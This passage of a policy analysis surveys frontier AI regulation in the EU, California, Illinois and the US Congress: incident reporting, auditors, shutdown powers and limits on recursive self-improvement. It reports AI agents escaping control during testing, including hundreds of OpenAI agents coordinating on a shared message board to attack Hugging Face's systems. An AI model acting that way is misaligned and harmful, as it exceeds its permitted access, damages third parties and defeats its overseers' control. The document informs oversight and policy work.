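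That is slow for AI, though not for the Commission. Christoph compares it with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of the law's duties taking effect and later investigated several other platforms. It imposed no fines in those cases during the first year, but Christoph thinks the companies began to take the rules more seriously. A slow case can still change how a company behaves, but it can't stop the company from releasing a dangerous model in the meantime.

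### Does the Act cover a model that escapes during a test?

The agents escaped while the companies were testing them, and the Act generally exempts research, testing and development that takes place before a model goes on the market. Lawyers quoted in the press think this exemption puts the incidents outside the office's powers. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, also say the current rules don't cover the testing phase. They want the rules to cover it, and they regret that the EU dropped separate plans to make AI companies easier to sue.

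The Commission rejects this reading. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, says the Act applies from the testing phase if a developer loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's internal market. That may be why the Commission asked whether the breaches had affected any organisations based in the EU. Bloomberg's sources made a separate argument that the incidents could count as failures to assess risk during internal research.

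The Commission has a reasonable case, because the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and an agent that reaches another company's live systems is in the real world even if nobody intended it. The exemption would also fit poorly if the company was already selling the model when it ran the test. But the companies can reply that the Act treats real-world testing as something a developer chooses to do, and that an accident is different. A court may have to decide, and until it does, the AI Office can't be sure how much authority it has over the stage where the worst incidents of 2026 began.

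### Compliance costs and pressure from Washington

The US government opposes international AI regulation because it fears that regulation would harm innovation. Virkkunen answers that well-designed rules create the trust that innovation needs, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. Compliance costs seem unlikely to be a serious obstacle for the biggest developers, given what they already spend on training. Smaller companies have more reason to complain, because even a model without systemic risk requires paperwork, and a company with a turnover of €50 million could in theory be fined €15 million, or 30% of its turnover. That is the maximum, however, and the Commission has to take proportionality into account.

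Trade retaliation is a more serious threat to enforcement. In July the Commission fined Google €890 million under a separate competition law. Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price". An EU official admitted to AFP that the bloc might hesitate to use its full powers against American firms, because Europe depends so much on their technology.

The AI Office is poorly protected against this kind of pressure because it belongs to the Commission, which also negotiates trade with Washington. Benifei wants the Commission to guarantee the office operational independence and more technical staff. The groups that wrote to von der Leyen argued that the system loses credibility if the Commission never imposes penalties where they are due. They are probably right, because companies that expect a trade dispute to protect them have less reason to answer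 the office's questions fully.

American policy can also deny Europe access to a model altogether. The EU's cybersecurity agency waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos after the US government restricted the model's distribution abroad, and the same official said this could happen again. The AI Office now has a legal right to demand access to models on the European market, but the US government could order a company to withhold a model that the Office has demanded. As a longer-term answer, Benifei proposes that Europe build its own chips and cloud services, and a publicly funded AI laboratory modelled on CERN, the physics centre in Geneva.

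## California's frontier AI laws and independent verification

California has no agency devoted to AI, but its law on frontier models has become the template for other American states. OpenAI and Anthropic are both headquartered in San Francisco, and Brookings' *Can California fill the federal void on frontier AI regulation* put the state's share of US economic output at 14.5%. A developer therefore can't easily escape California's rules by moving or by refusing to sell there. The rules are lighter than Europe's. They mostly require developers to write down how they manage catastrophic risk and then follow what they wrote, and the state is still working out who should check that they do.

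### The bill Newsom vetoed

State senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 passed both houses of the California Legislature in 2024. It would have applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, developers of these models would have had to assess whether a model could cause mass deaths or cripple public infrastructure, undergo a yearly outside audit, and be able to shut the model down. Several of the largest developers opposed the bill, as did eight of California's members of Congress, who called the dangers "hypothetical".

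Governor Newsom vetoed the bill that September. According to Jackson (2025), in *California Needs AI Law to Protect from ‘Irreversible Harms,’ Experts Say*, his main complaint was that it covered every large model regardless of risk and left out smaller models that might be dangerous. His veto statement asked for rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems can do, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, summarises other critics' argument that a threshold fixed in statute would go out of date, covering routine models and missing smaller ones that better training methods had made dangerous.

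These were fair criticisms of a compute threshold, but a year later Newsom signed a law with the same threshold. The veto's more important effect was to end the proposed audits and shutdown requirement. Wiener now says SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack. He may be right that OpenAI would have had to report it, but an annual audit could easily have missed the flaw that OpenAI's agents exploited.

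### A working group with a critic among its leaders

Newsom asked a group of experts for an alternative. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had been a prominent opponent of SB 1047; Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment. Their March 2025 draft asked lawmakers to make companies disclose risks, have independent third parties evaluate models, protect whistleblowers, and consider a system for reporting harmful models to the government (Ramirez, 2025, *California proposes recommendations for AI legislation*). More than 60 experts gave feedback, according to TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of ‘Irreversible Harms’*. The public could also comment on the draft.

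The final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), came out on 17 June and called its approach "trust but verify". Under this approach, the state trusts developers to design their own precautions because they know most about their models. It also requires them to disclose the evidence behind those precautions and gives officials and outside evaluators ways to check their claims. The group agreed with Newsom that size shouldn't be the only test of which models to regulate. It also noted how much had changed since the veto. For example, OpenAI's o3 model had reportedly outperformed 94% of virologists on one evaluation.

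Wiener then amended SB 53, a bill he already had before the Legislature, to follow the report. The July 2025 version included annual outside audits, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* traced to the group's recommendations, but the final law left them out. It kept disclosure, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, which were much less burdensome for developers. The working group gave researchers a real way to influence legislation, at least for ideas the industry could tolerate. Having an opponent of SB 1047 among its leaders probably helped, because it made the report harder to dismiss as the work of that bill's supporters.

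Researchers stayed involved after the law passed. In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment published *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), which gives guidance on carrying it out. One of its writers, Michael Chen, has since joined the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives reports under SB 53. Cuéllar, who also helped write it, is now Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, and Dean Ball, who advised the project, is now at OpenAI. These moves make it harder for the public to see such advice as independent, though they don't discredit the earlier work.

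### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so a model with 600 billion parameters would pass California's threshold after about 28 trillion tokens of training data.

The full set of duties applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must:

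- publish a safety framework that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and follow it;
- publish a transparency report for each new frontier model;
- send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months;
- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

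Developers with less revenue only have to publish a simpler report. The law doesn't prescribe standards for the frameworks, as the California Legislature noted in an analysis. A catastrophic risk is roughly one that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It includes harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model, but these last two count only if someone dies or is injured (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*). Dangerous deception by a model also counts if it happens outside an evaluation.

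The law protects employees who report dangers, including at companies too small to have the law's other duties, according to Wiener's remarks in a CalMatters hearing transcript. Lawmakers dropped contractors from this protection and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. For a company that just meets the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, while the EU's maximum fine is at least 3%.

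Three existing bodies share the work. The Office of Emergency Services receives the reports, the Attorney General can sue for penalties, and the Department of Technology advises the Legislature on changes to the law. An earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General make rules, but under the final version the Legislature has to pass a new law to update a definition or threshold.

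### What the first year produced

The public has mostly seen the companies' own frameworks. Incident reports and internal-use summaries are confidential, and the first annual anonymised summary of incidents isn't due until 2027, so outsiders can't tell how many incidents companies have reported. At a hearing in August 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether "anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

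Singer and colleagues want the law to generate evidence for later policy. They say several early design choices will shape for years how California manages risk, including which companies to cover, how detailed the frameworks should be, and how to sort incoming information about incidents.

A developer's revenue is a poor indicator of how dangerous its model is. The revenue threshold lets start-ups file a simpler report, but a company with rich investors and few customers could train one of the world's most capable models and also file only that report.

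How much detail a framework needs is a harder question, because the state can fine a company for breaking promises it chose to make. OpenAI's framework of May 2026 says the company will place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Nolan and Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, found no such tiers in the documentation for OpenAI's next three releases. According to the watchdog, OpenAI had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which has no category for loss of control. OpenAI says it is confident that it complied.

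If the state punishes OpenAI for this, other developers may promise less, but if it does nothing, their promises won't mean much. California could avoid both problems by requiring a minimum level of detail in every framework.

The Hugging Face attack exposed the problem with the incident rules. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told the August hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. No one had died or been injured, and lawmakers had limited several kinds of reportable incident to those that caused actual harm. The state would therefore learn of many losses of control only after somebody got hurt, which defeats much of the purpose of reporting. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, now wants SB 53 strengthened. In August it proposed requiring developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for behaviour that could break through a third party's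 security (Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

A lower threshold would also bring in many more reports. California says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). An office receiving every such report from several developers would need staff who can quickly tell minor incidents from serious warning signs.

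The office's cybersecurity centre runs the reporting portal, which is also open to the public (Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*). Judging an AI developer's risk assessment is unfamiliar work for emergency officials, who know how to coordinate responses to wildfires and earthquakes. With Chen, the office has at least one specialist in AI policy. AISI has a much larger technical team, but companies don't have to send it any reports. SB 53 doesn't give California a systematic way to check what companies tell it, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions, as Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argued soon after Newsom signed the law.

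### California sues OpenAI

On 16 November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. The suit relies on older, general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Bonta argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment. He also accuses the company of stonewalling his investigation and discouraging employees from raising safety concerns. OpenAI replied that it has cooperated and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major developer has.

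Bonta wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation (Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026)). The penalties would total only $200,000 if a court counted each of the 80 losses of control as one violation, though it might count them differently. The state also wants the court to make OpenAI monitor its agents and test them in secure environments, which would matter much more than the penalties. But a judge would then be writing safety requirements for one company after the event, when lawmakers could set them in advance for every developer.

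### The theory of regulatory markets

To add the missing checks, California is turning to private organisations. The theory behind this comes largely from Gillian Hadfield, now a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023) they argue that governments lack the expertise and speed to write detailed technical rules for AI, while companies left to regulate themselves don't answer to the public. Their alternative works roughly like this:

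1. The government decides what outcomes it wants, such as a maximum rate for some kind of accident.
2. It licenses private regulators that can show they are able to achieve those outcomes.
3. Every company in the industry must buy the services of a licensed regulator, but it can choose which one.
4. The private regulators compete to find better or cheaper methods.
5. The government watches the results and takes away the licence of any regulator that fails.

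Competition among private regulators is supposed to produce better methods of oversight, and the threat of losing a licence should stop them from attracting customers by being lenient. This could work well where accidents are common enough to count. For a catastrophe that has never happened, the government has no accident rate to measure, and it might not notice a lenient regulator until it is too late. There are also very few frontier developers, so a private regulator that loses one customer might lose a large part of its income.

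### California registers auditors, Illinois requires audits

On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two bills that draw on part of this theory. SB 813, by state senator Jerry McNerney, lets the state recognise independent verification organisations. Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive.

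In July lawmakers were considering a version of SB 813 with two levels of assessment, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). An ordinary auditor would check whether a system complied with state law. A verification organisation, which the committee called a "super-auditor", could judge whether the system went well beyond the legal minimum. A new commission would write the standards for both. Failing to meet a standard would not by itself make a company liable.

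Neither law requires frontier developers to hire a private verifier, so California is licensing verifiers without the compulsory demand that Hadfield and Clark's market depends on. Audit requirements appeared in earlier versions of at least four California AI bills but were gone from all of them by July, after business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, objected that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" as a profession and had no standards. The Chamber then opposed SB 813 unless it was amended, because it doubted that a seven-member commission could have the expertise to write standards for so many industries. That concern is reasonable, but someone has to write standards before audits can start, which is a reason to begin with licensing.

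Illinois's SB 315 largely copies California's law, including the $500 million revenue threshold, and adds annual independent audits that begin in 2028, according to Jonathan Tam of the law firm Baker McKenzie. Each audit report must state whether the developer substantially complied with the law, explain any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. It must also name the auditors, describe their methods and conflicts of interest, and be signed by the lead auditor. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill.

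The Illinois law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which hardly exist yet for frontier AI. If California writes good standards before 2028, Illinois auditors could use them. Without such standards, two auditors could examine the same company in very different ways and both claim to have followed best practice.

An Illinois audit is also limited because it only checks whether a developer complied with a law that mostly requires it to follow its own framework. A company with an undemanding framework could pass every year. California's higher level of assessment might fill this gap, but only for companies that volunteer.

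### Who pays the auditor, and who checks the audit

The Illinois law has developers hire their own auditors, and an auditor who writes a harsh report may not get the next contract. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies (CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*). Financial auditors have the same conflict of interest. After the energy company Enron collapsed, having had misleading accounts approved by its auditor, Congress created a board to inspect the firms that audit public companies.

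Anthropic's June 2026 policy framework proposes paying evaluators from government money or a common fund, so that none depends on a single developer. Newsom's advisers have suggested state officials could assign auditors to companies. Assigning auditors is probably the stronger protection, because even an auditor paid from a common fund may want a company to choose it again. But the officials would have to know enough to send biologists to assess biological risks and security engineers to assess hacking risks.

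Access matters as much as payment. The review of the Hugging Face attack by METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, shows what access auditors get when a company admits them voluntarily. They found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a shared message board and that 700 joined the attack. But OpenAI let them examine only 18 days of the agents' activity, although it had noticed irregularities weeks before that period began. They also agreed not to examine the company's safeguards or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, pointed out that the report therefore revealed little about OpenAI's failures as an organisation.

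Under the Illinois law, auditors can see all the materials they reasonably need, though companies may dispute what is reasonable. Anthropic's more specific proposal would give evaluators an unredacted copy of the developer's latest risk report, access to its most capable models and reasonable answers to their questions. Evaluators would have to protect trade secrets but could publish criticism of the developer, including its conduct during the review.

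In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Miles Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for describing how thorough an audit was. The lowest is an audit of a system over a limited period, and the highest is continuous checking designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. These levels would help keep readers from mistaking a brief review for a full inspection. A law could also require a higher level for more dangerous models, but a yearly audit like the one in Illinois could hardly reach the top level, since a developer may release several models between audits.

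Someone must also check the auditors. The July version of SB 813 would have let the state suspend or remove an auditor for misleading reports, conflicts of interest or poor records. In Illinois, the Attorney General and the emergency management agency can read the full audit reports, while the public gets a summary. But reading a report is a weak check if the reader couldn't have done any of the audit work, a problem the FAA had with the 737 MAX. A state that relies on private auditors still needs some of its own engineers who can repeat part of an audit.

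### The recommendations of November 2026

On 18 September, after the summer's hacking incidents, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend stronger laws by mid-November. Several of the ideas he asked them to consider, including outside evaluators and a "kill switch", resembled parts of SB 1047 (CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026)). The four outside experts who advised on the resulting report included Hadfield, who was helping to turn her own theory into law, and Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser.

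Newsom released the report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 18 November. Its recommendations would replace much of the trust placed in developers under "trust but verify" with requirements. The state would set baseline standards for safety, security and transparency that developers would have to meet throughout a model's development. Licensed verification organisations would turn the standards into tests and give regulators their unredacted findings. Developers would have 48 hours to report a critical incident, down from 15 days, and whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees.

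Officials could also order a company to shut down a model immediately, but only if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The order would take effect before a court reviewed it, but the developer could challenge it and ask a judge to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger passed. The Office of Emergency Services would then investigate what had happened. This procedure would be more predictable than the export-control order that took Fable 5 offline in June. It would still depend on officials recognising an emergency within hours, and it could do little about a model whose weights people had already downloaded.

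The most novel proposal, on recursive self-improvement, would require developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, and the state could cap the practice, according to Random Lengths News. This use would be difficult to measure because engineers already use AI models to write code, and a regulator would need to decide when an AI system stops helping a researcher and starts doing the research. Requiring disclosure first seems sensible, because the state would learn how companies account for this work before it had to make that decision.

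The report is not binding, and California currently has no power to issue the shutdown orders it describes. Legislators can introduce bills when they return on 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who will succeed Newsom in January, has said he wants to move quickly on incident reporting and "real shutdown authority", though he hasn't endorsed every recommendation. Anthropic welcomed the discussion of independent evaluation in a statement from Cuéllar, who helped lead the first working group.

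### Should a state be doing this?

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told the congressional hearing "AI at a Crossroads" that California and New York should not dictate AI policy for the whole country. States are supposed to experiment so that others can learn from the results, but when a very large state regulates a national product, companies may have to follow its rules everywhere. The Civitas Institute questions whether states have the authority and competence to regulate how companies train models. It worries that a badly drafted definition in California could hold back unrelated technologies, such as safer self-driving cars.

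People in other states have no vote in Sacramento, but Congress could pass a national law and has not yet done so. State bills are also converging on published safety frameworks, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* observes, so the patchwork is less chaotic than critics feared. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. But if California adopts its own baseline standards and shutdown orders, its law will differ more from those of other states, and the complaint about a patchwork will be stronger.

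The objection about competence is stronger. California cannot see the NSA's classified tests, and its emergency office doesn't have a team that could repeat AISI's evaluations. The state also depends heavily on the industry it wants to regulate. The *Los Angeles Times* cites an August report that California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. Budget projections suggest that this money helped turn the state's deficit into a surplus. This dependence didn't stop Bonta from suing OpenAI, but ordering a shutdown that costs a company billions would be harder. Congress could also pass a law that overrides California's rules.

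## The competing bills in the US Congress

Congress has not decided whether federal law should override state AI laws such as California's. By early December 2026, lawmakers had made more than half a dozen proposals for governing frontier AI, ranging from requiring published safety plans to permanently banning superintelligence. Some exist only as outlines or discussion drafts, and neither chamber has passed any of them.

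### From a ban on state rules to a federal floor

In 2025 Senate Republicans tried to impose a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. They put the moratorium in a budget bill, where it needed only a simple majority but had to concern the budget. The Commerce Committee therefore rewrote it to make compliance a condition of receiving certain federal broadband funds, according to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*. In July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it from the bill.

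The White House kept trying to preempt state AI laws, with an executive order in December 2025 and recommendations to Congress in March 2026. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, replied through his office that "only Congress can establish a national framework that preempts state laws".

In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, made the next serious attempt, a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. For three years, it would have overridden state laws on how companies develop AI models, but not state rules on how people use AI. Trahan's office told Saxena (2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*) that federal rules would have superseded frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois.

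Two technology trade associations backed the draft, while the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, and several consumer groups objected to the preemption clause. Lieu and the other leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI said that the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue" (Hendrix 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Charlie Bullock (2026) of LawAI, a legal research group, called the draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought the preemption made it worse than no law at all.

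A federal law can avoid this problem by setting a floor, which overrides only weaker state laws. In September a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Public Citizen asked the Senate for such a law, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). Two months later Trahan said a revised version of her bill would set a floor, and the sponsors of a rival bill made the same promise that day. But AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported on 4 December that lawmakers still hadn't agreed on preemption.

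Companies have a fair case for a single set of rules, since they sell the same model in every state. A federal ceiling on state rules would be easier to defend if the federal regulator could tighten its own rules as AI improved. Otherwise, Congress would have to act each time the rules became outdated.

### The FRONTIER Act

In July Obernolte and Trahan turned the safety part of their draft into a separate bill, H.R. 9925. The text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, as California's law does, and sorts their developers by what they earned and spent over the previous three years:

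- A large developer has more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI. It must publish a safety framework, follow it, and pay for an independent audit of its compliance every year.
- A very large developer has more than $5 billion in revenue and has spent at least $10 billion. A licensed verification organisation must also assess whether its precautions are adequate.

This assessment goes further than the Illinois audit, which mostly checks whether a company kept its own promises. The verifier must first show the government its methods and prove that it is independent of the industry. It loses its licence if the models it approved turn out to be inadequately protected, unless it had warned about the problem and the developer ignored its advice. This gives verifiers a reason to be strict, though a penalty imposed after a catastrophe would come too late to prevent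 it.

The bill counts precautions as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected loss is $1 billion, so a developer that predicted $10 billion in benefits could argue that the model passes. Nobody can reliably estimate either the expected loss or the benefits, and the developer has a strong incentive to overestimate the benefits.

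The coverage rules have gaps too. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet* pointed out that the June draft let a rich company with no revenue avoid the main duties, and gave Ilya Sutskever's start-up Safe Superintelligence as an example. The July bill still has a revenue test, though a lower one, so a company with no customers would still avoid those duties. Officials can also raise the thresholds but not lower them, even if better training methods make dangerous models cheaper to build.

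A new under secretary for AI security in the Commerce Department would run the system. The Commerce Secretary would choose this official, so the White House would probably have as much influence over the office as it now has over CAISI. The Secretary could also issue an emergency order to suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk".

Trahan's revision adds more incident reporting, as well as disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, according to a Politico report summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Obernolte hasn't signed on to it. The bill still lacks the binding federal safety standards that the September coalition regarded as a minimum. Some in the industry had opposed the June draft, and ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*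 said many observers expected it to fail.

### Evaluators inside the company

Two stronger bills appeared in early December. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican from Utah, released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, which is separate from Senator Mark Warner's proposal of the same name. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December.

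MONITOR would require companies to get a government licence before releasing an advanced model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says this would in effect make the Trump administration's current practice official. The bill would at least give companies a published law to follow. People who oppose licensing on principle, such as Narayanan and Kapoor, would presumably dislike this licence as much as any other.

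SAFE would instead place government evaluators inside AI companies to test each model before the company released it or used it internally. The model would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable when their models took unintended actions against other people.

An evaluator who works at the company can act earlier than an annual auditor, who mostly reads about tests that have already finished. The evaluator could check whether a test environment is properly sealed before anyone runs an agent in it, read the logs while the test runs, and ask the engineers about anything odd. Resident inspectors do similar work at nuclear plants.

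Who the evaluators work for also matters. *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) called in September for "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies, but MONITOR, like FRONTIER, relies on private verification organisations. Government evaluators don't depend on the company to renew their contract, but the government has to be able to hire them, and they would learn secrets that competitors and foreign spies want.

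A testing requirement is only as strong as CAISI's ability to keep up with new models, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out about a similar proposal from OpenAI. The paper adds that because there are only about five frontier companies, government testing could be faster and more independent than testing by a private industry built from scratch. Five evaluators at each company would total 25 people, which by the rough estimate made earlier is about as many as CAISI can afford in total on its $10 million.

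The Republican-backed legislation from the summer would give CAISI $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), a Russian newspaper report. By the report's estimate, that would pay for around 230 people.

### Limits on how fast AI may improve

SAFE is also the first bill to deal directly with the speed of AI development. Under the bill, CAISI could require companies to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" and "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

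A limit on inputs would be the easiest of these to check. Suppose a company used 10²⁷ operations to train its last model, and CAISI allowed a threefold increase over the next year. An evaluator could count the chips and the hours they ran, and stop the next training run at 3 × 10²⁷ operations. But if the company found a training method that was twice as efficient, the new model could improve as much as if the company had used six times the last model's computing with the old method.

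A limit on capabilities would avoid that loophole, but it needs a reliable test, and the company learns what a model can do only after training it. Officials would then have to decide what to do with a model that exceeded the limit.

The requirement for human oversight directly targets recursive self-improvement. CAISI might require a person to approve each major experiment. But if AI systems proposed thousands of experiments a week, that person could end up approving them without reading them, so the rule would have to define "meaningful" oversight. The draft also refers to companies specifying their own limits, which will do little unless CAISI can reject limits that are too loose.

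Other members of Congress have proposed both weaker and stronger measures. The office of Rep. George Whitesides, a California Democrat, says the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would only have CAISI track how well AI systems do AI research. His colleague Ro Khanna plans a bill that would prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards are in place, with criminal penalties for some company employees who break the rules, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

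### A shutdown power at Homeland Security

The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) is narrower. Lieu introduced it on 23 July with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), companies would have to keep the ability to shut down their systems, and would have to report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials.

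The bill covers a system if training it took more than $100 million of computing and an operator offering it to others earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Fines reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Even the lower rate would come to $730 million over a year, more than the $500 million in revenue needed for a system to be covered, so companies could hardly treat it as a cost of doing business, as they might a $1 million fine in California. But the bill gives the decision to a different department from the one that houses CAISI, where the government's main civilian experts on frontier models work.

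### Anthropic's draft and Amodei's principles

On 16 October, Politico published the draft bill that Anthropic had circulated privately. It would require the largest developers to test their models, publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report major incidents to the Commerce Department. Outside evaluators would review the companies regularly and report any imminent risk within 72 hours, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

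Critics mainly objected that it would be too hard to stop a model. To suspend one, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from its developer's control. No other federal agency could suspend a model.

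The judge would decide "without deference" to the government or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that blocking a model might do. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI noted that the draft didn't mention the harm of leaving the model in use. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft could make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is under existing law, partly because it would also prevent state courts and legislatures from suspending one.

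Evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. Bullock expects evaluators would then compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that promotes AI auditing, said a law that overrides state safety laws should at least create federal rules that can change over time.

Hashim credits the draft with better provisions than FRONTIER on company security, containment failures and automated AI research. After the Fable 5 suspension in June, Anthropic also had good reason to want a judge involved. But a court can protect a company from arbitrary orders without deciding every technical question anew. California's proposed shutdown order does this better, because it would take effect first and the company could challenge it afterwards.

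Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the preemption language was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints.

On 30 November Dario Amodei published an outline that goes much further than his company's draft. He wants companies to assess risks before training an advanced model or using it internally, and to meet safety thresholds before moving on to more capable ones. The government could block unsafe models, and independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to companies. States would remain largely free to pass stricter laws.

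Amodei also suggests a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to develop its successors. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) estimates that the length of tasks AI can handle doubles roughly every four months, so the wait would last half to three-quarters of that doubling time. It would give evaluators time to study the model but wouldn't limit how much more capable the successor could be. Common Dreams reported that Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety non-profit, called the waiting periods "too fast".

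Researchers Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project raised a more basic objection. They say nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become, so approving models one at a time would let companies "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". This criticism applies equally to SAFE and MONITOR. Without better tests, a regulator would have to refuse approval whenever it was unsure, which would come close to a pause.

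Bullock agreed with much of Amodei's essay but doubted that Anthropic would lobby for it. He said the company had so far promoted only one federal bill, which did almost none of what the essay recommends. Anthropic could prove him wrong by endorsing SAFE or a similar bill.

### Charters and a ban

Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington state, wants to license AI companies themselves. Under her National AI Charter Act, a framework she released on 1 October, Congress would decide whether each AI company valued at $1 billion or more could do business, and a new federal authority would grant charters to smaller ones. High-risk systems would have to be shown to be safe in isolated government facilities before release, and inspectors could order a shutdown directly.

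According to Broadband Breakfast, the framework also covers union rights, copyright and the ownership of data centres, but it doesn't define "AI company". Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, supports it because banks, drug makers and nuclear operators already need public permission to do business. But each extra subject gives another industry a reason to oppose the proposal, and a vote in Congress on every large company would invite intense lobbying.

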